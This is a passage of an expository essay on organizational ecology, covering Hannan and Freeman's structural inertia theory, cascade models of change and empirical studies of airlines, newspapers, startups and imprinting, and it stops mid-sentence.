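In 1984, Hannan and Freeman gave a different explanation of the liability of smallness. They argued that structural inertia, or resistance to change in core features, increases with size. A founder with five employees can often change course by talking to all of them, while a large organization works through departments, written rules and delegated authority, all of which the change may disturb. Hannan and Freeman also argued that selection favors inert organizations. If both claims are right, large organizations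 should die at lower rates than small ones.

Aldrich and Auster's four disadvantages, like small reserves, would make small organizations fail more often even if inertia had no effect on survival. Suppose two companies each attempt a reorganization that costs $2 million and fails. A company with $10 million in reserves can absorb the loss and try something else, while one with $1 million may have to close. A large company can also test a new activity in one division while the others carry on as before. Size may protect an organization that changes often, so a low death rate among large organizations is weak evidence that inertia protects them.

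The two explanations make different predictions about equally inert organizations. If size protects organizations only by making them inert, larger ones in this group should survive no better than smaller ones. If size protects them through reserves, cheaper credit or easier hiring, the larger ones should still survive more often, including when large and small ones attempt the same change.

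## How selection leaves behind organizations that resist change

The claim that inertia protects large organizations is part of a broader argument in Hannan and Freeman's 1984 paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. In 1977 they had assumed inertia and used it to argue for the importance of selection. In 1984 they argued that inertia is itself a result of selection. Organizations may differ a good deal in how readily they change, but those that change more readily fail sooner, so most surviving organizations are inert.

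The reversal made the theory easier to defend. The earlier version assumed that most organizations could not change, and critics could point to many that had. The new version requires only that organizations differ in inertia and that the more inert ones survive at higher rates.

### From reliability to inertia

Hannan and Freeman began by asking why people set up permanent organizations when a temporary team or a set of contracts can often do the same job more cheaply. Their answer was that organizations are unusually reliable and accountable. A reliable organization produces work that varies little in quality and timing. An accountable one can document how it spent its resources and reconstruct the decisions and rules behind a particular result. It needs records and procedures that make its decisions look rational to an outsider, even if it is neither honest nor wise.

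Clients, investors and regulators have reasons to prefer reliable and accountable organizations. Patients can seldom judge an operation in advance, so they may choose a hospital with dependable results over one that is cheaper or occasionally brilliant. Investors want accounts they can check, and regulators want to know who approved what. Since these outsiders control the business, capital and licenses that an organization needs, an unreliable or unaccountable organization is more likely to fail. Hannan and Freeman limited this claim to modern societies. They expected the demand for accountability to be strongest where risks are high, as in medicine, and where clients or employees stay for a long time.

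To perform consistently, an organization must reproduce its roles, lines of authority and channels of communication from day to day, even as people leave. Routines make this possible because staff can repeat a procedure without working it out again. It also helps if members take the structure for granted and don't reopen the question of who reports to whom.

The same things that make a structure easy to reproduce also make it hard to change. Routines depend on one another, so altering one disrupts others. Members who take an arrangement for granted may see changing it as wrong, not just inconvenient. Hannan and Freeman concluded that if selection favors reliability and accountability, and both require a reproducible structure, then selection also favors inertia.

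Inertia in this argument is largely a by-product. A bank's customers reward it for making payments on time, and the procedures that get the payments made also leave the bank unable to change.

Hannan and Freeman doubted that flexible organizations gain much from adapting, because managers can rarely foresee which structure will suit future conditions. If the future is uncertain enough, changes intended as improvements may turn out well or badly almost at random. Each change also uses resources and makes the organization less reliable while it is under way.

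### Slow compared with what?

Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as inert if its structure changes much more slowly than the conditions around it. By this definition, a university that takes five years to redesign its degrees is flexible if employers' needs shift once in a generation, but highly inert if they shift every two years. The university can therefore become inert while redesigning its degrees at the same pace as before, because employers' needs have begun to shift faster.

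An organization can also reorganize constantly and still count as inert, if each reorganization comes too late to respond to a threat or an opportunity. Hannan and Freeman pointed out that new organizations are among the most serious threats. If an established company needs two years to reorganize for a new market and an entrepreneur can build a company in six months, the newcomer may take the market before the older company is ready.

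This definition is sensible but hard to use, because a researcher has to measure how fast both the organization and its environment change, and historical records often contain little about either. It can also lead to circular reasoning, since anyone who learns that an organization failed in changing conditions can say it was too inert. A proper test therefore has to measure inertia before the failures occur.

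### Core and peripheral features

The argument applies to an organization's core features, which Hannan and Freeman ranked by how strongly internal and external pressures keep them from changing. Stated goals rank first, because an organization uses them to win legitimacy and resources. Forms of authority and the terms on which members take part rank second, followed by core technology, including equipment and skills. Marketing strategy, meaning the kinds of clients an organization serves and how it attracts resources, is the least constrained of the four.

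Everything else is peripheral, including the details of the organization chart and dealings with particular outside partners. Hannan and Freeman thought these features were easier to change because changing them arouses "relatively little moral and political opposition." Their example was a university, which regularly replaces its textbooks but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The curriculum underlies the university's identity and how it divides money among departments.

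Hannan later gave up the list of four core features. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), he, Pólos and Carroll called the restriction to four unfounded and noted that researchers had been treating a very wide variety of features as core. This is a serious problem for testing the theory, because researchers who decide which features are core after seeing the results can label every harmful change core and every harmless one peripheral. Hannan and colleagues proposed to judge a change by how many further changes it forces elsewhere in the organization, so even a new organization chart can be a major change if it forces many others.

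### Age, size and complexity

Hannan and Freeman explained the liability of newness by arguing that organizations become more inert with age. They assumed that a structure gets easier to reproduce as routines settle and members learn their roles.

Hannan and Freeman considered small organizations less inert than large ones, so small organizations should try to change their core features more often. They should also be more likely to die in the attempt.

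Hannan and Freeman used "complexity" to mean the pattern of links among an organization's parts. When each department relies on several others, a change in one forces adjustments in the others, so reorganization takes longer than it would if the departments worked almost independently. Hannan and Freeman assumed that the death rate rises with the length of a reorganization, and they concluded that "complexity increases the risk of death due to reorganization."

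### The hundred organizations over twenty years

In the example of 50 rigid organizations with a 10 percent yearly chance of failure and 50 flexible ones with a 30 percent chance, selection alone raises the rigid share from 50 to 78 percent in five years. The ratio of rigid to flexible organizations grows each year by a factor of 0.9 / 0.7, or 9/7. After five years it is (9/7)⁵, or about 3.5 to 1, with an average of 29.5 rigid and 8.4 flexible organizations remaining.

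New organizations also enter real populations, so in the last column of the table, 10 rigid and 10 flexible organizations join at the end of every year.

| Years elapsed | Rigid share without newcomers (%) | Rigid share with newcomers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 71.0 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 73.8 |

Without newcomers, the population becomes almost entirely rigid, though only about six of the original 100 organizations are left by year 20. With ten newcomers of each kind a year, the rigid share levels off at 75 percent. The number of each kind stops changing when yearly failures equal yearly arrivals, which happens at 100 rigid organizations with a 10 percent failure rate and 33.3 flexible ones with a 30 percent failure rate. From then on, each year's failures raise the rigid share to 79.4 percent, and the newcomers bring it back to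 75 percent.

Rigid organizations make up three-quarters of this population because they last ten years on average, while flexible ones last only three and a third. No organization has changed, and the result doesn't require any of them to have tried to survive.

What founders choose to build matters too. If a share p of the newcomers is rigid, the long-run rigid share is

(p / 0.1) / (p / 0.1 + (1 − p) / 0.3).

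When p is one-quarter, this equals one-half. A researcher who saw equal numbers of rigid and flexible organizations might conclude that rigidity made no difference to survival, even though the flexible ones were failing three times as often.

The example also casts doubt on the evidence for the 1984 assumption that organizations become more inert with age. Half of each year's newcomers are rigid, but among organizations that have lasted ten years the share is 92.5 percent. Because flexible organizations disappear faster, comparing young organizations with old ones can make it look as if individual organizations become rigid over time. Researchers have to follow the same organizations over time to find out whether they do.

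The arithmetic starts from two assumed failure rates, so it cannot explain why flexible organizations should fail more often. That explanation has to come from the argument about reliability.

### How one change forces others

Hannan and colleagues studied the disruption that change causes. They treated an organization as a set of units, some of which impose rules on others. If headquarters adopts a new accounting system, a division that followed the old rules perfectly may now violate the new ones. It then has to adapt, and its changes may put the departments below it in violation too. The new system can thus set off a cascade of changes that perhaps nobody fully planned.

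Let p now be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly under it. The expected number of forced changes is the sum of p^k over every downward path from the unit that started the cascade, where k is the number of steps in the path. Suppose an organization has three units, A, B and C, and p is 0.5.

| Design | Changes forced if A starts | Average over all three units |
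|---|---|---|
| A directs B and C | 2p = 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A directs B, and B directs C | p + p² = 0.75 | 0.42 |
| A directs B and C, and B also directs C | 2p + p² = 1.25 | 0.58 |

Hannan and colleagues call the average in the last column the intricacy of the design, and the expected time a unit takes to complete a forced change its viscosity. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing after a change. If a forced change takes a unit six months, the expected totals for the three designs are 2, 2.5 and 3.5 months.

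Three assumptions connect this lost time to failure. Units that are reorganizing miss more opportunities, organizations that miss more opportunities accumulate fewer resources, and organizations with fewer resources have a higher hazard of failure. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive warned against distraction during reorganization before the company spun off Agilent Technologies, telling the units involved to "keep the plane flying," a reference to early pilots who crashed because they were absorbed in fixing a warning light. From the three assumptions, Hannan and colleagues proved that a change raises the hazard more when the product of the organization's intricacy and viscosity is higher. They also proved that longer reorganizations are more dangerous, which Hannan and Freeman had assumed.

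The model makes several simplifying assumptions that Hannan and colleagues describe as temporary. Within an organization, the probability p is the same for every linked pair of units, all forced changes take the same time on average, and each unit is equally likely to start a cascade. A more important limitation is that the model includes the harm done by reorganizing but not any later benefits of the new structure. General Motors, for example, decentralized in 1920 and went on to dominate its industry. Hannan and colleagues suggest that it survived the disruption because its main competitors were probably having similar trouble.

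### Theorems on the evolution of inertia

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) used this approach in *The evolution of inertia* to revisit the 1984 conclusion. They considered architectural inertia, a persistent resistance to changing an organization's formal structure. Their main theorem is that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

Suppose that no newcomers arrive, each organization keeps its own level of inertia, and more inert organizations are more likely to survive. At the start, equal numbers lie above and below the median level of inertia. A larger fraction of the upper half survives, so more than half of the survivors lie above the old median, and the new median must be higher. For example, if 100 organizations are spread evenly over five levels of inertia, with yearly survival rates of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, the median organization is at level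 3 at first. The median survivor is at level 4 after five years and level 5 after 15.

When the population isn't closed, a steady supply of flexible newcomers can stop the rise, or keep it from starting if enough of them arrive, as the earlier example showed.

The other theorems concern how strongly selection favors inertia. Hannan and colleagues found that it does so more strongly as intricacy increases. When units are closely linked, each change sets off a longer cascade of further changes, so organizations that change readily fall further behind those that do not.

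Selection also favors inertia more strongly when an organization's structure is opaque, meaning that the people who start a change cannot see how all the units are connected. They underestimate how long the reorganization will take and begin changes they would otherwise have rejected. Unforeseen adjustments also take longer because nobody could plan for them. In 1999 Xerox reorganized its billing and its sales force at the same time, merging 36 administrative centers into three and moving salespeople from regional to industry groups. Billing errors multiplied, customers left, and within 18 months the new chief executive had lost the job.

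Opacity explains why well-meaning managers would keep making changes that endanger their organizations. If they could foresee all the harm a change would do, they could reject changes not worth making, and the ability to change easily would not put an organization at a disadvantage.

Cultural asperity is the fraction of officially permitted structures that an organization's own culture rules out. If the rules allow ten ways to organize a department and its members would accept only four, asperity is 0.6. Asperity has the opposite effect on selection, weakening it. This theorem is surprising, because members who object to a change on principle tend to prolong the reorganization, which ought to make changing more dangerous. A possible explanation is that a hostile culture discourages managers from starting changes. Organizations with little architectural inertia would then behave much like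 those with a lot, so selection would have less difference to act on.

### When flexible organizations do better

The advantage of inertia depends on how often conditions change. Suppose that in some years an upheaval destroys 60 percent of the rigid organizations in the example, while 30 percent of the flexible ones still fail every year. If upheavals occur in a fraction q of years, the rigid organizations' average yearly survival over a long period is 0.9^(1 − q) × 0.4^q. This drops below the flexible organizations' 0.7 once q exceeds about 0.31, so selection would favor the flexible organizations if upheavals occurred in more than roughly three years out of ten.

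Even then, flexible organizations benefit only if they can finish adapting before conditions change again. If a reorganization takes three years and the market shifts every year, they spend resources on the change and still end up with the wrong structure. Flexibility should help most when upheavals are frequent but the new conditions last long enough to adapt to.

Change can also carry little risk. A retail chain whose shops operate independently can try a new layout in one shop and abandon it if sales fall. In the cascade model, p is then close to zero, the other shops have nothing to adjust, and the experiment hardly affects the chain's chance of failing. The 1984 argument should be weakest for organizations whose parts are this independent.

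The inference that a reproducible structure is also inert is more doubtful, because an organization can have routines for changing its routines. Carmakers regularly retool their plants for new models while continuing to deliver cars, and a hospital can run its old and new record systems side by side until the new one works. Accountability can even require change, as when a new law obliges banks to reorganize how they approve loans. If organizations can be both reliable and flexible, customers who reward reliability do not by themselves cause selection to favor inertia.

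Hannan and Freeman could reply that these changes are peripheral, or that organizations have practiced them many times. Few organizations practice replacing their goals or their form of authority. This reply is fair in the case of a university dropping the liberal arts, but it depends on a clear distinction between core and peripheral features, and Hannan and his later coauthors abandoned the original way of making that distinction.

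Inertia may also spread just because it accompanies another trait that helps organizations survive. Suppose that large organizations have a 5 percent chance of failing each year and small ones a 20 percent chance, and that rigidity does not affect survival. The population starts with 50 of each, and 40 of the large ones and 10 of the small ones are rigid. After five years, the overall share of rigid organizations will have risen from 50 to 62 percent. The share will still be 80 percent among large organizations and 20 percent among small ones, because rigid and flexible organizations of the same size fail at the same rate.

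## What happens to organizations that do change

If selection favors inertia because change is dangerous, organizations that change their core features should fail more often than similar organizations that do not. Researchers have tested this prediction since the 1980s, with mixed results. One difficulty is that a change can affect survival in two ways.

### The risk of changing and the value of the result

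In 1995, the sociologists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished the process effect of organizational change from its content effect. The process effect comes from going through the change. Staff have to learn new routines, managers neglect customers while they reorganize, and outside partners must adjust to new arrangements. The content effect comes from the new state, which may suit the organization's circumstances better or worse than the old one. A weekly newspaper that becomes a daily may lose money in the confusion of the first months and still end up in a safer position.

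Suppose an organization has a 10 percent chance of failing each year. A change doubles that chance for two years and then, because the new structure is better, cuts it to 5 percent. The table gives the share of organizations that survive if they never change, change once at the start, or change every three years.

| Years elapsed | Never change (%) | Change once (%) | Change every three years (%) |
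|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 38.9 |
| 7 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 22.5 |

A single change would look harmful in a study that lasted five years but helpful in one that lasted nine. The organizations that keep changing do worst, because they spend two years out of every three in the dangerous period. The 1984 argument compares organizations that change readily with those that do not, so it could be right even if a single change usually helps in the end.

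*The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) describes how researchers usually try to separate the two effects by adding two variables to a model of the failure hazard. One switches from 0 to 1 when an organization changes and measures the immediate jump in risk. The other counts the time since the change and shows whether the risk falls afterward. A fall is ambiguous, though, because the disruption may be wearing off or the new structure may be better than the old one.

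### Charities, savings banks and airlines

Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker published the first test in 1986, using voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. According to the summary in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey 1991), organizations that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail. Changes in goals and structure had no such effect, and replacing the chief executive, which Singh and his coauthors treated as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk of failure. The result for goals fits the theory poorly, since Hannan and Freeman ranked stated goals first among the core features. But an organization can rewrite its goals without changing what it does, so these changes may often have been smaller than they looked.

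Results were similarly mixed in an early version of Heather Haveman's study of California savings and loan associations, where three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five made no detectable difference. Beck and colleagues count the 1992 published version among the studies that did not support the prediction.

Kelly and Amburgey chose US airlines because they expected both inertia and the need for change to be strong there. A federal board had controlled entry, exit and fares since 1938, and Congress ended those controls in October 1978. From 1962 to 1985, Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines, 62 of which failed, and recorded four kinds of change in strategy. The table shows their estimates of each change's effect on the logarithm of the failure hazard.

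| Change | Number of changes | Effect on log hazard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From several products to one (such as cargo only) | 20 | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| From one product to several | 25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Selling off subsidiaries | 10 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Diversifying into other businesses | 34 | −0.50 | 0.43 |

None of the four effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Kelly and Amburgey concluded that changing strategy did not affect an airline's chances of survival. The data are too limited to support such a firm conclusion. The estimated effect of 0.72 for selling off subsidiaries would mean that doing so doubled the hazard, but the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a sixfold rise.

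Kelly and Amburgey also measured change by the number of changes an airline had made so far, a count that never falls. Their estimates therefore average the effect of a change on the risk of failure over all the years that follow it. If the risk rose for two years and then dropped below its old level, the average effect could easily be close to zero.

The airlines did not respond to deregulation as expected either. They became less likely to diversify or to sell off subsidiaries, and no more likely to change their product mix. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that airlines put their resources into flying because deregulation had opened up new opportunities there. Many airlines changed in ways the study did not count, such as adopting hub-and-spoke routes and frequent-flyer programs, so an airline could appear inert in the study while it was rebuilding its whole network.

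### Change as a second founding

In *Resetting The Clock* (1993), Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett studied 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over a 193-year period. They found that a change immediately raised the hazard of failure, but that the increase then faded. The title refers to the idea that a changed organization is in some ways new and faces the liability of newness again.

At the average survival rates for US establishments, a change that returned a ten-year-old establishment to a new one's odds of survival would cut its chance of lasting another five years from about 76 to 49 percent. Few changes could justify such a loss, but most would leave some of what the organization has learned intact.

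The process effect also appears among US carmakers from 1885 to 1981. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) found that moving the center of its technological range raised a company's risk of failure, after accounting for the advantages and disadvantages of its new position.

How long the danger lasts should depend on how an organization's units are linked. In the cascade model of Hannan and colleagues, a change in one unit can force changes in the units under it. Suppose each forced adjustment takes six months. If unit A directs B and C separately, a change in A makes both adjust at the same time, and the reorganization takes six months. If A directs B and B directs C, C cannot start until B has finished, so the reorganization takes a year, although the units do the same amount of work. If A also directs C, then C has to adjust twice, first to A and then to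 B. The reorganization still takes a year, but B and C spend a total of 18 months adjusting instead of 12.

Some adjustments surprise even people who know the organization well. Hannan and colleagues point out that a rule may apply only under conditions that have not occurred for years, so everyone has forgotten it. When a change brings those conditions back, some unit breaks the rule without knowing it exists.

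The model implies that the hazard climbs throughout a reorganization, as missed opportunities drain the organization's resources. Among the Finnish newspapers, the extra hazard was greatest right after the change. Both could be true if most of the newspapers reorganized quickly, but checking this would require knowing when each reorganization ended. Kelly and Amburgey had no data on how airlines' units were linked or how long their changes took, so they could not test this part of the theory.

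### Firms that change because they are already failing

Organizations do not change at random, so comparing the failure rates of those that changed and those that did not can mislead. Suppose a population contains 100 weak firms, each with a 30 percent chance of failing this year, and 100 strong ones, each with a 10 percent chance. If 40 of the weak firms and 10 of the strong ones replace their strategies, and the change has no effect, the expected failure rate will be 26 percent among firms that changed and 18 percent among the rest. Change will look dangerous because weak firms were more likely to try it. If 40 strong firms and 10 weak ones change instead, the rates will be 14 and 22 percent, and change will look protective.

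Beck and colleagues showed how much this matters with data on 1,380 new firms in and around Munich. They first compared firms that had changed with firms that had not. Then they compared each firm with itself before and after the change, which removes any lasting difference between strong and weak firms. The table gives the estimated effect of five changes on yearly employment growth, in approximate percentage points.

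| Change | Comparing different firms | Comparing each firm with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a new location | +5.1 | −2.4 |
| Enlarging the premises | +10.2 | −1.9 |
| Raising more equity | +8.3 | −1.0 |
| Changing legal form | +5.6 | 0.0 |
| Replacing the chief executive | −0.2 | −10.7 |

In the first comparison, the first four changes seem to help and replacing the chief executive seems harmless. In the second, only replacing the chief executive has a statistically significant effect, which is large and negative. The first four are mostly changes that growing firms make. Beck and colleagues classed them as peripheral and the replacement as core, and concluded that the results fit Hannan and Freeman's theory.

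This is good evidence that ordinary comparisons can mislead, but weaker evidence for the theory. Comparing a firm with itself removes only differences that stay constant. A firm whose business has just started to decline may replace its chief executive for that reason, and its growth will probably be lower afterward whoever is in charge. The firms also averaged only 2.2 people in their first year, so replacing the chief executive often meant losing the founder. The analysis also left out firms with fewer than three years of employment figures, including many that failed early.

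Survival is harder to study this way, because an organization fails only once and researchers cannot compare its failures before and after a change. In ordinary models of the Munich firms' mortality, all five changes, even replacing the chief executive, appeared to lower the risk of failure. Beck and colleagues think these estimates are probably biased too. One remedy, which Henrich Greve proposed in 1999, is to estimate how likely each organization was to change and include that probability in the model of its performance. This works only if researchers know enough about what prompts organizations to change.

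### Which changes are dangerous

Dobrev and colleagues read the literature as mostly supporting the claim that core changes raise mortality. A year earlier, Beck and colleagues had found the literature inconsistent. They cited studies of bicycle makers and of women's and racial minority organizations in which change was harmful in the short term, and two studies of the wine industry in which it was not.

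Some of the disagreement arises because studies define "core" change differently. The Toronto researchers treated a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while Beck and colleagues treated it as a core one. An earlier study by Dobrev counted replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as core. Judging each change by how many other changes it forces would avoid the inconsistency, but it requires detailed records from inside the organization.

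The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Hannan and Freeman made. Moving to a different market or clientele can raise the risk of failure for a time, as it did for the carmakers and for the Toronto charities that changed their service area. Little of this evidence concerns forms of authority, which should be among the most dangerous features to change. The tests also don't show that organizations that change their core features generally have shorter lives. The estimates may understate the effect of the process of changing when thriving firms make most of the changes, and overstate it when failing firms do.

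### Whether one change leads to another

The Finnish newspapers were also more likely to repeat a change they had just made, though this tendency faded too. Kelly and Amburgey had found the same kind of momentum among airlines. For all four changes in strategy, an airline that had made a change before was more likely to make it again. Kelly and Amburgey proposed that inertia should include carrying on in the same direction, so an airline that keeps buying subsidiaries out of habit would count as inert. They also suggested that practice may turn a disruptive change into a routine, as one reason they found no effect of change on failure.

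Momentum could be an illusion. If some organizations are always more inclined to change than others, those that have already changed three times will mostly be the ones most inclined to change, so they will change again at a high rate even if past changes have no effect. Beck and colleagues looked for this in records of Viennese newspapers between the world wars and of the written rules at a German bank and a manufacturing company. In ordinary models, earlier changes mostly appeared to make further change more likely, but when each newspaper or rule was compared only with itself, earlier changes made further change less likely. They concluded that organizations refine their structures and then have less need to alter them.

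Comparing a newspaper with itself over time is also biased. A newspaper that changed its printer once in ten years had made no earlier changes when it did so and made none afterward. It will therefore seem to have become less willing to change, even if it chose the date at random. Many of the 38 newspapers that changed how often they appeared must have done so only once, because they made only 61 such changes in all. The data do not show whether one change makes another more or less likely.

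### Whether organizations slow down with age

Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to change their core features less often as they age. Early tests of this also gave mixed results. Singh, Tucker and Agnes Meinhard followed 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto from 1970 to 1982, and Joel Baum followed 756 of the city's day care centers from 1971 to 1989. In both populations, older organizations were more likely to change. Among the airlines, older companies were less likely to narrow their product mix or to diversify, while the other two changes showed no clear relationship with age. Kelly and Amburgey note that day care centers and voluntary social service agencies were fairly new kinds of organization, so even the oldest may not have been old enough to start changing less often.

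Counting changes also treats a small adjustment and a complete overhaul as equal. In *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2015), Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos used patents to measure how far 61 biotechnology firms moved. They recorded which of 2,458 technical subclasses each patent's citations fell into, and defined the distance between two patents as the number of subclasses on which they differed. A firm's speed was the distance between its whole patent collection in one year and in the next.

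Firms slowed down as they aged. A firm's estimated speed fell by about 0.8 a year at age 5 and about 0.3 a year at age 15, from a starting level of roughly 8.5. These figures come from comparing each firm with itself at different ages, so they cannot arise merely because fast-moving firms failed and slow ones survived.

Part of the slowdown may come from the measure, because it averages over old patents as well as new ones. Suppose a firm adds ten patents every year, each six subclasses away from the nearest one it already holds. When its collection grows from 10 to 20, its speed is 10 × 6 / 20, or 3. When the collection grows from 90 to 100, its speed is 0.6, although its new patents are still six subclasses away. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos controlled for the number of patents and got the same main result with other measures of speed, which makes it less likely that the slowdown is entirely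 an artifact. They did not test the assumptions needed to infer a firm's internal structure from its patented inventions.

One explanation for the slowdown is how long members have lived with existing arrangements. If a random fifth of the staff leave each year and new people replace them, average tenure is 0.8 years at the start of the second year, 2.4 at the start of the fifth and 3.5 at the start of the tenth, and it never exceeds 4. People who have worked under an arrangement for longer are more likely to resist changing it. Change therefore slows, and the arrangements grow older and harder to change. In this account, an organization with high turnover should stay flexible for longer.

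de Figueiredo, Rawley and Rider (2015), in *Why Are Firms Rigid?*, tried to identify the source of resistance among 2,814 hedge fund firms between 1994 and 2005. Older firms were less likely to launch a new kind of fund. If skeptical investors were holding them back, the older firms that did launch one should have needed an unusually good record beforehand, but their record was worse than that of younger firms. If new funds simply cost older firms more to set up, they should have launched only the most promising ones, yet their new funds also did worse. de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that internal politics was the main obstacle, because powerful managers blocked good ideas that threatened them and approved poor ones that suited them.

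The conclusion depends on the assumption that old and young firms have equally good ideas to choose from. Older firms may already have launched their best funds. Some may have started a new fund because their existing ones were doing badly, in which case poor results before and after the launch would have the same cause.

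## How founding conditions persist

The arrangements that older organizations defend often date from their first years. In the 1965 chapter that introduced the liability of newness, Stinchcombe observed that organizations of the same kind tend to appear in bursts and to keep features of the period in which they arose. American college fraternities, for example, came in three waves, and those from each wave kept features of their period long afterward. The first wave followed the secularization of Northern liberal arts colleges in the 1840s, and the second began in the South in the late 1860s. In the third, between 1900 and 1920, Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded fraternities that opposed discrimination.

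Founders have to build organizations with what is available at the time. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a summary of the chapter, lists the main influences as economic and technical conditions, the elites who control necessary resources, and the labor market. A company founded before the telephone, for instance, could not plan to run distant branches by phone, so it needed local managers with authority to make decisions.

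Sociologists now call this imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it in 2013 by three elements. An organization passes through a brief period when it is unusually sensitive to its surroundings, and it takes on features that reflect them. Those features then persist even when the surroundings change a great deal.

### Why a founding feature lasts

Many law firms are partnerships, a form they inherited from an earlier era. Partnership may have lasted because it still works best for legal work, because partners would lose power under another arrangement, or because clients distrust a law firm with outside shareholders. Perhaps law firms once took several forms, and those that were not partnerships failed.

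These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Why the feature lasts | Founders free to choose today | Organizations that drop it | Past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It still works best | Choose it again | Do worse and stay worse | More common without it |
| Habit, interests and legitimacy protect it | Often choose something else | Meet resistance, then may do as well or better | About as common with it as without it |
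| Rivals without it failed | May choose either | May do no worse if conditions have changed | More common without it |

Filling in the last column requires records of organizations that no longer exist. Suppose an industry began with 100 firms, half of them partnerships. If 20 percent of the partnerships and 4 percent of the others survive a century, partnerships will make up 10 of the 12 survivors. A historian who looked only at those 12 might conclude that nearly every founder of the period had chosen partnership, when most of the apparent pattern would come from partnerships' higher survival rate.

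### Founders' employment models in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies recorded what founders had intended and then followed their firms. An early report, *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan 1996), examined how founders' ideas about employment shaped personnel management in 100 young technology firms. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001) describes a larger sample of 173 firms, each with at least ten employees. The typical firm was six years old when interviewers first visited in 1994 or 1995.

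Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind," and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. The researchers coded the answers on three points: what would tie employees to the firm, how the firm would select them, and how it would control their work. The codes allow 36 combinations, but five of them account for just over half of the founders.

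Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the two answers for 156 firms.

| Founder's model | Tie to the firm | Selection | Control | Firms | Chief executive gave the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
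| Commitment | Emotional bond | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Other combinations | Various | Various | Various | 70 | 48 |

By this count, 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent, kept the same type of model. Hannan and colleagues count about half of the firms as having changed, though, probably because a firm could switch between combinations grouped as "other."

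Baron and colleagues found that 64 percent of firms with a founder still as chief executive had kept all three parts of the model, compared with 24 percent of other firms. Some of this gap may be an artifact, since a founder who was also chief executive could answer both questions and would tend to answer them consistently.

The firms' staffing is better evidence that founders had a lasting effect. The founder's model predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's model did not. This also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, since the chief executive's model should then have predicted current staffing at least as well.

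### What happened when firms changed the model

Firms that changed their model had higher staff turnover. Baron and colleagues had usable turnover figures for 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 percent of their employees a year. In their simplest analysis, the square root of a firm's turnover rate was 2.59 if the model had not changed and rose by 0.66 for each of its three parts that had. Squaring the results gives turnover of about 7 percent for an unchanged firm and 21 percent for one that had changed all three parts. Baron and colleagues report this gap as only 3.9 percentage points because they squared the difference between the two roots instead of taking the difference between their squares. The effect of change remained after they controlled for the firm's age, size, industry and changes of chief executive.

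Those who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. For each part of the model that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 percentage points higher, even among firms with similar recent turnover. In a separate analysis of 54 firms, higher turnover went with slower revenue growth.

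Baron and colleagues also argue that some changes are worse than others. Switching from the star model to bureaucracy seemed especially disruptive, while switching from bureaucracy to the engineering model seemed to reduce turnover. But each of these findings is based on a single firm.

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They counted a sale as a failure only if press reports and analysts described it as the end of an unsuccessful venture. Firms that had changed their employment model failed at about three times the rate of those that had not. Hiring a chief executive from outside made no detectable difference if the model stayed the same. Because so few firms failed, the estimate for changing the model alone is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times the rate of unchanged firms.

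No firm founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only about 11 of them. If each had the sample's average 18 percent chance of failing, all 11 would survive by chance about one time in nine.

Changing the model had no clear effect on a firm's chances of going public. Among the 42 firms that went public after the interviews, market value grew about 5 percent a month more slowly if the model had changed under existing leadership, and 3 percent more slowly if an outsider had also taken over. Hannan and colleagues calculate that a 5 percent difference would leave the unchanged firm worth 5.8 times as much after three years. Their equation implies a smaller gap, roughly 3.6 times, because it also includes a slight tendency for differences in value to shrink.

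Hidden trouble at a firm could have caused both its change of model and its later failure. The researchers knew only that a firm had changed by the time of the interview, so they could not compare its condition just before and just after the change. Hannan and colleagues reply that investors valued changed and unchanged firms about equally on their first day of trading, which would be odd if the changed firms were already weaker. This reply is reasonable for firms healthy enough to go public, but it provides little evidence about the private firms that failed.

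The departures of long-serving staff suggest that employees' interests and expectations help protect a founding model. Selection may also preserve it, because if firms that drop their founding model fail more often, the old firms that remain will be more likely to have kept theirs than firms in general.

### Founding in crowded times

The number of competitors at founding can also leave a mark. In 1989 Carroll and Hannan proposed that organizations founded when their population is crowded fail at higher rates throughout their lives, an effect they called density delay. Density is the number of organizations in a population. Current density affects failure as well, so researchers have to separate the two. A simple version of the model is

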